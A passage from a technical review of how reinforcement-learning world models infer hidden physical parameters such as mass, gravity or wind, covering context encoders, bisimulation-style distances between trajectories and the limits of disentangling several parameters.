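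The table compares DALI with two models that received the true parameters. One received them only in the part of the world model that encodes observations, and the other also received them in the rest of the world model and the policy. Each score is the mean of the middle half of the results across ten training runs and the test settings. For DALI, the table shows the version that did better in each environment, which was the one with the cross-modal loss in Ball-in-Cup and the one without it in Walker.

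| Extrapolation test | DALI | True parameters, encoder only | True parameters throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, measurements | 0.372 | 0.227 | 0.278 |
| Ball-in-Cup, images | 0.273 | 0.187 | 0.242 |
| Walker, measurements | 0.781 | 0.702 | 0.749 |
| Walker, images | 0.758 | 0.777 | – |

DALI's Ball-in-Cup score from measurements was also 88 percent higher than that of DreamerV3 trained across the same range of settings without a context encoder. But these Ball-in-Cup scores are all low compared with those inside the training range, where every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95. When one parameter was inside the training range and the other outside, a model given the true parameters beat DALI on Ball-in-Cup from images (0.625 against 0.603).

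An inferred parameter can be more useful than the true one. Röder and colleagues suggest that this is because models given the true values overfit to the ones they were trained on. Such a model has never received a gravity of 19.6 as input, whereas an encoder may map the ball's unfamiliar motion to a vector close to those the policy was trained on. That would help the policy but make the vector a worse record of gravity. These scores therefore measure how useful the context vector is for control, and they don't show that the encoder has recovered gravity or string length. When the team changed one coordinate of the vector, the imagined ball moved as if both gravity and string length had changed.

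### What the window theorem guarantees

Röder and colleagues also offer a theorem about how much a short window can reveal. Writing θ for the hidden parameter, it states that the encoder can achieve

I(θ; eₜ) ≥ (1 − δ)h(θ)

The mutual information I measures how much the context vector reduces uncertainty about θ. The differential entropy h measures how widely θ is spread before any data arrive, and δ is a small number that sets the target. According to the theorem, the encoder needs a number of training windows proportional to 1/δ², each with a length K of order log(1/δ)/λ, where the mixing rate λ describes how quickly observations become independent of earlier ones. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the paper gives a window of about 64 steps, compared with 1,000 in a full episode.

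The theorem assumes that θ is fixed within an episode, that small changes in θ cause only small changes in the dynamics, and that the observations contain Gaussian noise. For a given θ, the dependence between observations must decay exponentially with the time between them. This condition can hold only when θ is given, because the shared parameter otherwise links every step of an episode. A single observation must change the relative likelihood of two parameter values by at most a fixed factor, and the encoder must be able to approximate any continuous function. The actions must also be exploratory enough that any two different values of θ produce distributions of windows whose Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how distinguishable they are, is at least αK for some positive constant α.

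These conditions conflict when θ is continuous. As two values of gravity approach each other, the divergence between the windows they produce shrinks towards zero, so no single α can work for every pair. The proof avoids this by replacing the continuous range with N separate points. Its exponential rate holds for choosing from a finite list of settings, but the error shrinks much more slowly when estimating a continuous quantity. In the earlier cart example, quadrupling the number of commands only halves the best possible error.

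The use of differential entropy causes a further problem, because its value depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose that string lengths are spread evenly between 0.15 and 0.45 metres. The differential entropy of an even spread is the natural logarithm of its width:

- In metres it is ln 0.3 = −1.20. The theorem then guarantees at least −1.19 units of information when δ = 0.01. Mutual information is never negative, so even an encoder that ignored its input would satisfy this.
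- In centimetres it is ln 30 = 3.40. The guarantee is now 3.37, which leaves as much uncertainty as an even spread about 1 centimetre wide.
- In millimetres it is ln 300 = 5.70, and the remaining spread is about 1 millimetre.

The encoder, the data and the true mutual information are the same in all three cases. As δ shrinks, the bound guarantees an accuracy of about one unit, whatever the unit is. This happens because the proof sets log N approximately equal to h(θ), which is correct only if the N points lie one unit apart. A version for a finite list of settings could use ordinary entropy, which is never negative and does not depend on units. The bound would then mean that a short window is nearly always enough to identify the setting that produced it.

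The paper also presents the theorem as proof that a separate context encoder is essential. But the inequality only guarantees that DALI's recurrent state holds at least as much information about θ as DreamerV3's, minus a small error, so the two could hold the same amount. The claimed saving in data compares windows of K steps with full episodes of T steps, but a recurrent network that reads a whole episode has also read its first K steps. The theorem is better read as an argument that short windows can be sufficient than as evidence that ordinary recurrent memory is inadequate.

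### One latent vector for many transitions

A method from 2026 comes closer to the idea behind the permuted loss. Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, trained a model of a real quadrotor that flies in changing wind. The model starts from the known physics of a rigid body and learns only a correction:

ŝₜ₊₁ = f_physics(sₜ, aₜ) + D(sₜ, aₜ, z)

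A recurrent encoder computes the latent vector z from a short window of states and actions. During training, the model uses a single z to predict the corrections for many transitions from the same stretch of flight. As with the permuted loss, encoding a fact that is useful at only one moment does little to reduce the total error. Encoding the wind reduces it more because the wind affects every transition. The physics term also helps by accounting for much of the ordinary motion without z.

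One of two further terms in the loss makes the overall distribution of latent vectors resemble a standard normal distribution, so that Xing and colleagues can draw random vectors and train the policy in imagined winds. They point out that this matching does not make the latent vector identifiable or give its coordinates a meaning. They also found that it can collapse the representation if applied before the prediction loss has separated the conditions.

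The other term trains a network to reconstruct the whole window of states and actions from z. It improved predictions over several steps, and the team says it helps retain information about the trajectory. But because the window includes positions and commands, which are passing information, training on this term favors storing them in z, a drawback for anyone who wants to isolate the hidden parameter.

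Even so, in simulated flights with 17 wind conditions, the latent vectors formed clear clusters by wind direction and strength, although training used no wind labels. When the team changed the wind during a real flight to a direction the model had already learned, the quadrotor returned to its earlier accuracy in about 1 second, compared with about 5 seconds for a method that fits a new correction after every change. Under large disturbances, its average tracking error was 6.4 centimetres, against 13.7 for that method. A motion-capture system supplied precise positions in these tests. Xing and colleagues warn that with noisier onboard sensors, the model could treat measurement error as a change in the dynamics.

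### When the parameter changes during a run

The wind experiment goes beyond the original definition of a hidden parameter, because the wind changes in mid-flight. The permuted loss is poorly suited to such changes. If someone adds a second kilogram to the cart halfway through a run, k/m falls from 2 to 1. About half of the permuted predictions then use a memory from the wrong half of the run, and each of these is wrong by 0.1 metres per second under a full command.

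Using absolute errors limits the damage. A memory from the second half is used once at its own step, where the ratio is 1, and once at a random step, where the ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The stored value that minimises the expected absolute error is the current ratio, 1. With squared errors it would be 1.25, which lies between the current ratio and the earlier one. Even so, the ratio no longer passes the test for constant information, and the ordinary part of a split memory would hold it alongside velocities and commands, with nothing to distinguish it from them. Reale and Russell leave this case to future work, and note that different quantities change at different speeds, with temperature shifting over hours and wind over seconds.

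Encoders that read a window can follow a change, but shortening the window to follow it faster makes the estimate less precise. Ten steps after the cart's load increases, a 50-step window still contains 40 steps from the lighter cart. If all commands are equally strong, the fitted ratio is then 1.8, although the true ratio is 1. A 10-step window contains only new data by that point, but with the random disturbances assumed earlier (0.02 metres per second), the smallest possible standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.028 to 0.063.

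Murillo-González and Liu avoid a fixed window by detecting when conditions change. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of how long the present conditions have lasted. At each step, it empties the window if the newest data are more likely to start a new stretch of conditions than to continue the current one. It then compares incoming data with a library of known situations and passes the closest match, as a single number, to the dynamics model. During training, it adds a new entry when nothing in the library is close enough.

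Murillo-González and Liu tested this on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly through five gates while the wind switched at random. Adding the situation number to an otherwise identical model raised the reward by 34.2 percent after training on 100,000 transitions and by 43.6 percent after 5 million. In one of the three wind environments, more data lowered the reward, from 279 to 64 without the situation number and from 280 to 191 with it. They suspect that the larger dataset contained more wind patterns, which made a model that could not distinguish them perform worse.

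In this method, however, a situation can change while the setting stays the same. The algorithm models the joint distribution of states, actions and next states, so a change in what the robot is doing can look like a change in its environment. A drone that stops hovering and begins a long turn produces different velocities and commands even if its payload and the wind stay the same. This is acceptable for control, and the authors intend a situation to cover the robot's own state as well as its surroundings. Recovering hidden parameters would require modelling the next state given the present state and action, so that a new manoeuvre alone would not count as a change.

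Some changes have no single moment to detect. Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *TRACE*, model gradual change as a moving mixture of a few fixed mechanisms. Each mechanism k has a matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ that describes how the underlying variables affect one another from one step to the next, and at time t the system follows

W(t) = α₁(t)W⁽¹⁾ + α₂(t)W⁽²⁾ + …

The weights α are never negative and add up to 1. The method first learns each mechanism from data in which only that mechanism operates. For a new recording, it finds the weights at each step by least squares and smooths them over time.

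On synthetic data with five mechanisms, three of them active in each test, the recovered weights had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. Two versions of a model that assumes sudden switches reached 0.67 and 0.72. On a 26-frame recording of a car making a turn, the correlation was 0.96 against 0.24, but the true weights are unknown there, so Fan and colleagues used a stand-in computed from the car's velocity. Recovery gets harder as more mechanisms act at once. With seven active mechanisms, eight underlying variables and the most complex pattern of change, the correlation for the weights fell to 0.46. The correlation for the combined matrix W(t) remained at 0.998, so the model still described the system's behaviour correctly but could no longer attribute it to the right mechanisms.

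TRACE would need changes before it could be applied to the cart or the drone, because it requires training data labelled with the mechanism that produced it, requires the number of mechanisms to be specified, and doesn't model actions. Even with those changes, its weights would track a parameter's effect rather than its physical value. For example, if a cart with k = 2 grows from 1 to 2 kilograms, k/m falls from 2 to 1. When half of the extra mass is on board, k/m is 1.33, so the weights would be one third for the light cart and two thirds for the heavy cart, rather than equal.

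A better-separated representation does not always help a policy cope with such changes. *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Haket, 2025) trained policies to drive a simulated racing car from images while the friction of the track changed during each episode, either abruptly or in smooth cycles. The thesis calls a representation "disentangled" if it has one coordinate for each factor. To encourage this, it adds a task in which a classifier, with a separate small network for each coordinate, learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive representations from pairs that are further apart in time. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, earned clearly more reward without this extra task than with any version of it. The gap appeared in the second half of training and persisted on 100 new tracks, for both kinds of friction change.

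Haket urges caution because the friction experiment used only one environment. The task of recognising consecutive images may also explain part of the result by favouring passing information over friction. The easiest way to recognise consecutive images is to use things that change steadily, such as the car's position relative to the next bend. Friction that stays the same for many frames is little help in telling neighbouring frames from distant ones within that stretch. The experiment measured only driving reward, so it does not show whether any of the trained networks represented friction.

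## Building a distance between trajectories

Permuted-memory training encourages a world model to store the cart's ratio k/m, but it does not determine how the memory represents that ratio. Suppose the memory has two entries and the prediction function f multiplies them to get the ratio. The memories (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) then both give a ratio of 2 and the same predictions, although their entries differ by a total of 4.5. The memory (1, 1) differs from (1, 2) by only 1, yet it halves the cart's predicted response to every command.

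Reale and Russell conclude that the world model provides the only meaningful way to relate two memories, so the second stage of their method compares the predictions the memories produce.

### From predictions to an embedding

Reale and Russell sample P reference pairs of a state and an action, (sₚ, aₚ), from a large set of trajectories. They also sample a set of memories, and run the trained world model on every combination of a memory and a reference pair. The distance between two memories is the average difference between their predictions:

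d(hᵢ, hⱼ) = (1/P) Σₚ ‖f(sₚ, aₚ, hᵢ) − f(sₚ, aₚ, hⱼ)‖₁

Both predictions start from the same state and action, so any difference between them comes from the memories. Reale and Russell call this distance a latent bisimulation metric, after an older family of distances between states.

They then train a second network e, the embedding, which maps each memory to a point. Its training minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ | ‖e(hᵢ) − e(hⱼ)‖₁ − d(hᵢ, hⱼ) |

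so that the L1 distance between two points (the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates) matches the distance d between the two memories.

This target is itself an L1 distance. Stacking all of a memory's predictions into one long vector and dividing by P gives

F(h) = (1/P) [f(s₁, a₁, h), …, f(s_P, a_P, h)]

and d(hᵢ, hⱼ) is exactly ‖F(hᵢ) − F(hⱼ)‖₁. It follows that d obeys the triangle inequality: the distance between two memories is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. It is zero exactly when two memories give the same predictions on every reference pair. Strictly speaking, this makes d a pseudometric, because two different memories can be at distance zero. That is what the method needs, since (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) should count as the same.

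F itself is therefore always a perfect embedding, but it is unwieldy. With 12 state variables and 1,000 reference pairs, it has 12,000 entries, and computing them for each new memory takes 1,000 runs of the world model. The network e instead produces a shorter vector in one pass. A single number is enough if raising the hidden parameter moves each entry of F in only one direction, because the distances then add up along a line. It cannot reproduce all the distances if some entries rise and then fall, since the distances no longer add up.

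The world model produces a new memory at every step, so the distance between two trajectories also changes at every step. At the start, all memories are empty and all distances are zero. A small distance early on may therefore mean only that the runs have provided little information so far.

The embedding's benefit is that nearby points have similar effects. It cannot add information about the parameter, because the memory is its only input. Reale and Russell tested this benefit with a nearest-neighbour method, which estimates a run's parameter from the most similar of 30 labelled runs. The embedding was only marginally better than time-invariant memory on the mountain car, but much better on the drone and on a simulated robot arm that pushes a ball with motors of unknown strength. Reale and Russell attribute the difference to the systems' complexity. The mountain car has two state variables,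 while the others have at least twelve, which gives the world model many more ways to encode the same parameter.

### The cart's distances

Let the cart have k = 1, and let the reference pairs use the commands 1 and −1. The predicted next velocity is v + 0.1u/m, so the predictions for two masses differ by 0.1 × |1/m₁ − 1/m₂| on every reference pair, whatever the velocity. For masses of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms the distances are:

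- 1 to 2 kilograms: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05
- 2 to 4 kilograms: 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.025
- 1 to 4 kilograms: 0.1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.075

The last distance is the sum of the other two, so the three carts lie on a line, at positions 0.1/m. Distance along this line depends on how much the mass affects the motion, not on the difference in kilograms. The step from 2 to 4 kilograms adds twice as much mass as the step from 1 to 2 but covers half the distance, and all carts heavier than 4 kilograms lie within 0.025 of the 4-kilogram cart.

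This spacing also determines how precisely a cart's mass can be inferred from its position in the space. With an error of 0.005 in that position, the estimate for a 1-kilogram cart could fall between about 0.95 and 1.05 kilograms, while the estimate for a 4-kilogram cart could fall anywhere between 3.3 and 5 kilograms.

### Reference pairs and units

The distances depend on the choice of reference pairs. If half of the reference commands were zero, all three distances would halve, and if all were zero, the distances would be zero. In this example the distances stay in the same proportion to each other, but when settings differ in more than one way, the choice of reference pairs can change which runs are closest.

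Suppose some carts have a dragging brake that removes half of their speed per second, so that v' = v + 0.1u/m − 0.05v. The table compares a plain 1-kilogram cart with a 2-kilogram cart and with a 1-kilogram cart whose brake drags.

| Reference pairs | Plain to loaded | Plain to dragging |
|---|---|---|
| At rest, full commands | 0.05 | 0 |
| Coasting at 2 metres per second | 0 | 0.1 |
| Half of each | 0.025 | 0.05 |

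The plain cart is indistinguishable from the dragging cart when the reference pairs are taken from rest, and from the loaded cart when they are taken from coasting.

Sampling reference pairs from recorded trajectories weights each situation by how often it occurs. This works well for measuring how differently two systems usually behave, but it understates the effect of a parameter that matters only in rare moments, such as the stiffness of an object that a robot briefly touches. Pooling trajectories from all settings can also pair a memory with a state that is never reached in the memory's own setting. For example, the model may have to predict how a heavily loaded cart moves at a speed that only light carts reach. Such predictions can't be checked against the recorded data, but they count as much as any others in the distance.

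The units matter because the L1 norm adds up differences in all the state variables. Suppose the predictions for two drones differ by 0.1 metres per second in vertical speed, and those for another two differ by 0.2 percentage points in battery charge. The second pair is further apart if charge is measured in percent (0.2 against 0.1), but the first pair is further apart if charge is measured as a fraction (0.1 against 0.002). Dividing each variable by its typical change in one step stops the distance from depending on the units, though it is still a choice about how much each variable should count.

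The world model also limits the distance because its function f predicts a single value. A parameter that made the cart's random disturbances larger without shifting their centre would therefore produce no distance.

### The standard bisimulation metric

The term "bisimulation" comes from the theory of concurrent programs. In a decision process, two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. Exact equality is too strict for estimated quantities, so Ferns and colleagues replaced it with a graded distance in 2004. In the form given by Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, it satisfies

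d(s, s') = maxₐ { |r(s, a) − r(s', a)| + γ W(d)(T(·|s, a), T(·|s', a)) }

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is a discounted distance between the two distributions of next states. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. W uses d to measure how far probability moves, so the definition is recursive. Two states are close if their rewards are close and their next states are close. Because γ is less than 1, exactly one bounded distance satisfies the equation.

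The maximum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes a common replacement that averages the rewards and next states over one policy's actions. This version is easy to calculate for the cart if the mass is counted as part of the state. Suppose the reward is the cart's velocity, the policy always gives a full command, and γ is 0.9. After t steps from rest, carts of 1 and 2 kilograms have velocities of 0.1t and 0.05t. The distance between their starting states is the discounted sum of the reward differences, Σₜ 0.9ᵗ × 0.05t = 4.5.

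Reale and Russell's distance between the same two carts is 0.05, because it has neither the reward term nor the recursive future term. Without the reward term, it does not measure whether a difference matters to the task. If the reward were 1 at every step regardless of velocity, the standard distance would be zero, but theirs would still be 0.05. It also does not measure what a one-step difference leads to. A small difference soon fades in a system that damps disturbances, but when a robot is balancing a pole, it can grow until the pole falls.

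Removing the reward term without replacing it would reduce the equation to d = γW(d). The largest distance between any two states could then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if all distances are zero. Reale and Russell's version replaces the reward term with the difference between predicted states, in the units of the recorded variables. This is also convenient for recorded runs, which may contain no rewards.

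### Distances between tasks

Zhang and colleagues define a distance between settings that is closer to Reale and Russell's. They study hidden-parameter block decision processes, in which the agent receives observations such as camera images, each of which determines the underlying state. For two values of the hidden parameter,

d(θᵢ, θⱼ) = max over s, a of W(T_θᵢ(s, a), T_θⱼ(s, a))

This is also a one-step comparison without rewards, but it takes the largest difference instead of the average. For the three carts it gives the same 0.05, 0.025 and 0.075, and adding reference pairs with zero commands would not reduce these distances. However, a single state-action pair determines the result, and with a learned model this may be the pair where the model is most wrong.

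Computing the maximum is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues use an average over the states that the policy visits. Their model predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next state, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the squared distance between two such distributions is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖Σ₁^½ − Σ₂^½‖²

Unlike Reale and Russell's distance, this one can register a parameter that changes only the size of random disturbances.

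As printed, the training loss departs from the definition by comparing predictions from different states in the two environments. Two environments with identical physics would then get a target distance of about 1 whenever one cart was at rest and the other was moving at 1 metre per second. Reale and Russell avoid this by using the same reference pair for both memories. The method that uses this loss also needs a label for each environment, which an encoder turns into a vector. Reale and Russell replace the label with the memory.

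Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots. In each family of tasks, they varied one property, such as friction or foot size, to create eight ordered versions. They trained on four and tested on two between those and two beyond them. On the versions beyond the training range, the method earned more reward than all the alternatives, including a copy that gave each environment a label vector but had no distance loss. On one robot, the label vectors alone did not help. When the team updated only the vector for a new environment, forecasts over 100 steps also improved faster with the distance loss than without it.

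Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a label as input. Their system, SimBelief, infers a task belief, a vector that represents what the agent has learned about its current task, from past observations, actions and rewards. The distance between two beliefs has three terms:

d(zᵢ, zⱼ) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| + W₂(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) + ‖Iᵢ − Iⱼ‖₁

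R is the predicted reward and T is the predicted next state. I is an inverse-dynamics model, which takes two successive states and predicts the action taken between them. As in the previous method, the two sides of each comparison come from different samples, so they can differ in state as well as in task.

If the reward function is the same in every setting, as in the original hidden-parameter definition, the reward term is zero for identical states and actions. The inverse-dynamics term would space the carts differently from the transition term. To gain 0.02 metres per second in one step, a cart with k = 1 needs the command u = 0.2m, which is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for masses of 1, 2 and 4 kilograms. The inverse-dynamics term therefore puts 2 and 4 kilograms twice as far apart as 1 and 2 kilograms, whereas the transition term puts them half as far apart. Both are legitimate measures of the effect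 of mass. The transition term measures how much the motion changes for a given command, and the inverse-dynamics term measures how much the command must change for a given motion. Adding them gives a spacing between the two that depends on their units.

SimBelief adapted better overall than the established methods that Zhang and Qian compared it with on six simulated tasks with rare rewards, using three training runs per task. It also did better on some tasks outside the training range. These tests varied the goal, such as a target speed or position, rather than the physics, so they are evidence that the distance helps an agent recognise what it should do, but little evidence that it helps recover a parameter such as mass.

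### Dynamics that count as equivalent

A method can also arrange trajectories by behaviour without calculating a numerical distance. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* that different physical causes can have nearly the same effect on motion. They therefore define a function ψ that maps the physical parameters θ to the properties relevant to the task, and treat two settings as equivalent if ψ(θ) = ψ(θ'). For the cart, ψ could be the ratio k/m.

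Their encoder turns a window of recent states and actions into a vector z. Besides a prediction loss, it trains with a contrastive loss, which for two windows i and j from the same setting is

−log { exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/λ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/λ) }

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and λ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when zᵢ is close to zⱼ and far from the vectors of the other windows in the batch.

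The training data specify only whether two windows share a setting, not how different two settings are. Similar settings end up close together because some of their windows look alike; Xu and colleagues call these windows bridge samples. The loss also spreads the vectors out as evenly as possible. For the carts, this could produce the order 1, 2, 4, but the loss doesn't require the first gap to be twice the second. A setting with many training examples may also take up more room than its effect on motion justifies. Reale and Russell's embedding has explicit numerical targets, so its distances can be compared in size as well as in order.

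Xu and colleagues trained four simulated robots while varying mass, joint damping, friction and motor torque. The table gives the average reward on five settings from the training range. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) is an established method that uses the true parameters during training.

| Robot | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,030 | 3,239 | 1,678 |
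| Walker2d | 2,462 | 4,884 | 3,194 |
| Ant | 2,888 | 5,184 | 4,108 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,128 | 5,799 | 6,636 |

The contrastive loss helped on all four robots, but the method still did worse than RMA on HalfCheetah. There, the vectors of neighbouring settings hardly overlapped, and Xu and colleagues note that the distances between vectors grew out of proportion to the differences in dynamics. They suspect that the loss also makes the policy too smooth for a gait that needs sudden, forceful commands.

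They also tested whether smoothness alone explains the gains by replacing the contrastive loss with a technique that limits how sharply the encoder's output can change. On Ant, the replacement performed slightly better within the training range (5,538 against 5,184) but much worse with damping at 2.2 times its normal value (2,612 against 4,789). The gains therefore depended on how the encoder arranged the settings as well as on smoothness.

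In another experiment, Xu and colleagues varied only mass during training and then changed the damping. The encoder still arranged the unfamiliar damping values in order. The researchers' explanation is that high damping and high mass both resist motion, so the encoder places both on one scale of resistance. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which preserves neighbourhoods but not distances, so it supports the order of the values but not their spacing. The transfer failed when the parameter varied in training had a much weaker effect than the new one. The shared scale also makes it harder to identify a cause, because a position on it could mean extra mass or extra damping.

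The contrastive loss requires knowing which windows share a setting. In unlabelled logs, windows from the same run are assumed to share a setting, but different runs may or may not share one. Treating all runs as having different settings would push apart two flights with the same payload, which the distance should place close together. Xu and colleagues list removing this requirement as future work.

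### Faults of learned metrics

Researchers have more experience with distances between observable states, which they use to make policies ignore distractions. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong identified two ways learning such distances can fail. They studied Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an embedding so that the distance between two embedded states matches the difference in their rewards plus γ times the distance between their predicted next embeddings. The target therefore depends partly on the embedding being trained.

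If rewards hardly differ, the embedding can collapse to a single point. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proved that the policy-based distance between two states cannot exceed the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. Early in training on a task with rare rewards, the agent may receive only zero rewards, which makes every distance zero.

The embedding can also explode. Suppose the model's predicted next embeddings are 20 percent further apart than the current ones, and γ is 0.9. Leaving rewards aside, each round of training then multiplies the distances by 1.08, so they grow tenfold in 30 rounds. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong saw this happen on a pole-balancing task after narrowing the range of angles that earned a reward to 1 percent of its usual width. Limiting the length of the embedding vectors kept the distances stable and let the agent earn the maximum reward. On a mountain-car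 task with rare rewards, the agent succeeded only with both this limit and an extra reward for reaching states that the model predicted badly.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses collapse by replacing the observed difference in reward with a predicted one. Its proof that the distances do not vanish assumes the predicted reward contains random error. This error can keep states apart, but it does not ensure that the distances reflect behaviour.

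Reale and Russell's method avoids both feedback loops because it calculates the target distances from a trained world model before training the embedding. It can still collapse in a different way if the world model's predictions do not depend on its memory. All predictions then agree and all distances are zero, even if the memory contains the parameter.

A larger study raises the question of whether learned distances deserve credit for the improvements reported with them. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared five methods, including DBC, across 370 combinations of tasks and distractions. DBC, a common point of comparison in earlier work, did worst. Besides reward, they measured how well an encoder filters out distractions, using a score they call the denoising factor:

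(N − S) / (N + S)

S is the average distance between two observations with the same underlying state but different distractions, and N is the average distance between two random observations. A perfect encoder scores 1, and one that does not distinguish the two cases scores 0.

Most of these methods combine the distance loss with other losses, so Luo and colleagues also trained encoders on the distance loss alone, using data that a separate agent collected. These encoders filtered out some distractions, but fewer than encoders trained to predict their own next representation. Adding the distance loss to that prediction loss generally did not improve results. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a network's internal values, often made more difference. It raised the reward of DeepMDP, a prediction method with no distance loss, from 381 to 891 on a task where a four-legged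 robot runs. SimSR, the best of the distance methods on tasks of this kind, scored 847.

The gap between the theory and the methods is part of the explanation. The version of the metric that takes a maximum over actions ignores distractions perfectly but is too hard to approximate, and the policy-based version is not guaranteed to ignore them completely. Practical methods also use rewards collected under older policies and transitions predicted by an imperfect model.

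These findings cast some doubt on the gains from distances between tasks, although Zhang and colleagues included a comparison without the distance loss. The findings apply less directly to Reale and Russell's method, which uses distance to separate settings rather than distracting images and trains its embedding on the distance loss alone. Its improvement over time-invariant memory on the drone and the pusher arm therefore comes from the embedding stage. The test is still small, with four hidden parameters in three environments, and it does not compare the embedding with simpler ways of rescaling the memory.

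### Keeping the payload and discarding the background

Recent work on planning from images uses similar distances to discard information the task does not need. World models that learn by predicting their own future representations tend to store slowly changing features, such as the background, because these are easy to predict. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adds an encoder that shrinks the distance between two images if the model predicts similar next states for them. Like Reale and Russell, it leaves out the reward. But its target is γ times the distance between the predicted next embeddings, so mapping every image to the same point satisfies it perfectly. An extra loss prevents this by keeping the embeddings spread out. In the paper's maze task, the main direction of variation in the pretrained image features mostly reflected background and layout, so this loss concentrates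 on the other directions.

In the maze task with the original background, the planner succeeded in 78 percent of trials and DINO-WM, the world model it builds on, in 80 percent. Across five kinds of visual change, the planner's success rate rose by an average of 3.1 percent of its original value, or about one trial out of the 50 in each condition, while DINO-WM's fell by 21.5 percent. In a block-pushing task with only 1,000 training samples, the planner's success rate fell by 7.8 percent and DINO-WM's by 47.6 percent. The planner started with a lower success rate on this task (36 against 48 percent), but its average under the visual changes was still higher.

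A payload does not change during a run, so it is an even slower feature than most backgrounds, and a method that discarded everything slow would discard it too. Toso and colleagues instead select features by their effect on what happens next, which should keep the payload and remove the background. Their encoder may still miss the payload, because it processes each image separately and a sealed package looks the same at any weight. They also choose the two actions in each comparison independently, so a difference between the predictions may come from the actions.

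## Telling several hidden parameters apart

The distance between two flights is a single number, so if both the payload and the air temperature changed, it can't be split into a payload part and a temperature part. Reale and Russell avoided this case by assuming a single hidden parameter, and in the drone tests they made the second parameter visible. They note that in many real applications the number of hidden parameters may be unclear. Separating several hidden parameters requires a representation that is disentangled in the second sense, with one coordinate for each parameter.

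### Why good predictions do not fix the coordinates

Suppose that two hidden parameters, θ0 and θ1, affect a system, and that one world model stores them as they are. Another model stores

θ̂0 = (θ0 + θ1)/2 and θ̂1 = (θ0 − θ1)/2

This mixture loses no information, since θ0 = θ̂0 + θ̂1 and θ1 = θ̂0 − θ̂1. The prediction function can undo the mixing and make the same predictions, but the mixed coordinates are much harder to interpret. For example, the parameter values (θ0, θ1) = (3, 1) become (θ̂0, θ̂1) = (2, 1). Raising θ0 to 5 changes the mixed coordinates to (3, 2), while raising θ1 to 3 instead changes them to (3, 0), so θ̂0 rises by 1 in both cases.

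The permuted-memory loss is the same for both models, because the average of two constants is also constant. Feng and colleagues' guarantee also allows the context's components to be mixed, because it holds only up to an invertible transformation of the context. A similar ambiguity may explain why one coordinate of Röder and colleagues' context vector changed both gravity and string length.

Reale and Russell's embedding rules out some mixtures because it has to match L1 distances. Suppose θ0 changes only a drone's predicted climb and θ1 only its predicted forward speed, each by one unit per unit of the parameter. Two runs that differ by 1 in both parameters are then a distance of 2 apart. In the mixed coordinates they differ by 1 in θ̂0 and by 0 in θ̂1, a distance of only 1, so the mixed coordinates fail as an embedding. Whenever the effects of two parameters add up in this way, each coordinate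 of an exact embedding can depend on only one of them. If both parameters affect the same state variables, however, their effects can reinforce or cancel each other, and this guarantee no longer holds. Reale and Russell did not train an embedding with two parameters hidden at once, so there is no evidence of how much it helps in practice.

### A proof that data alone are not enough

The ambiguity goes far beyond sums and differences. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, considered a vector z of two or more hidden factors that are statistically independent, so that its probability density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)… They proved that infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the range of z to itself, have both of these properties:

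- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j
- f(z) has the same probability distribution as z

The first property means that changing any one factor changes every new coordinate, so each coordinate mixes all the factors. The second means that no statistical test on the coordinates can detect this mixing. For example, if θ0 and θ1 are independent standard normal variables, so are (θ0 + θ1)/√2 and (θ0 − θ1)/√2. A model that uses the new coordinates can undo f before generating anything, so it produces exactly the same data as the original. A method that uses only the data therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

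The theorem shows that no single method can separate the factors without labels under every possible data-generating process. It covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It does not rule out success when the process has known structure and the method uses it. Both conditions are necessary, since an assumption built into the model has to be true of the data.

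Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with 50 random seeds for each configuration. The random seed and the strength of the regularisation seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no reliable way to identify, without labels, the models that separated the factors well. Someone who trains ten world models on the same flights may likewise get ten different coordinate systems and be unable to choose among them by prediction error.

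Trajectories have more structure than unordered images. The same parameters act at many different states, and each parameter may affect only some of the variables.

### An additive model with on/off switches

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris used this kind of structure in their 2013 paper. Their model predicts the change in each state variable as a sum of contributions:

s'_d − s_d = Σₖ z_kad w_kb f_kad(s) + noise

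Here k, d, a and b index the hidden factors, state variables, actions and settings, respectively. The weight w_kb is the value of factor k in setting b. The function f_kad describes how the factor's effect varies with the state, and z_kad is 1 if factor k affects variable d under action a and 0 otherwise.

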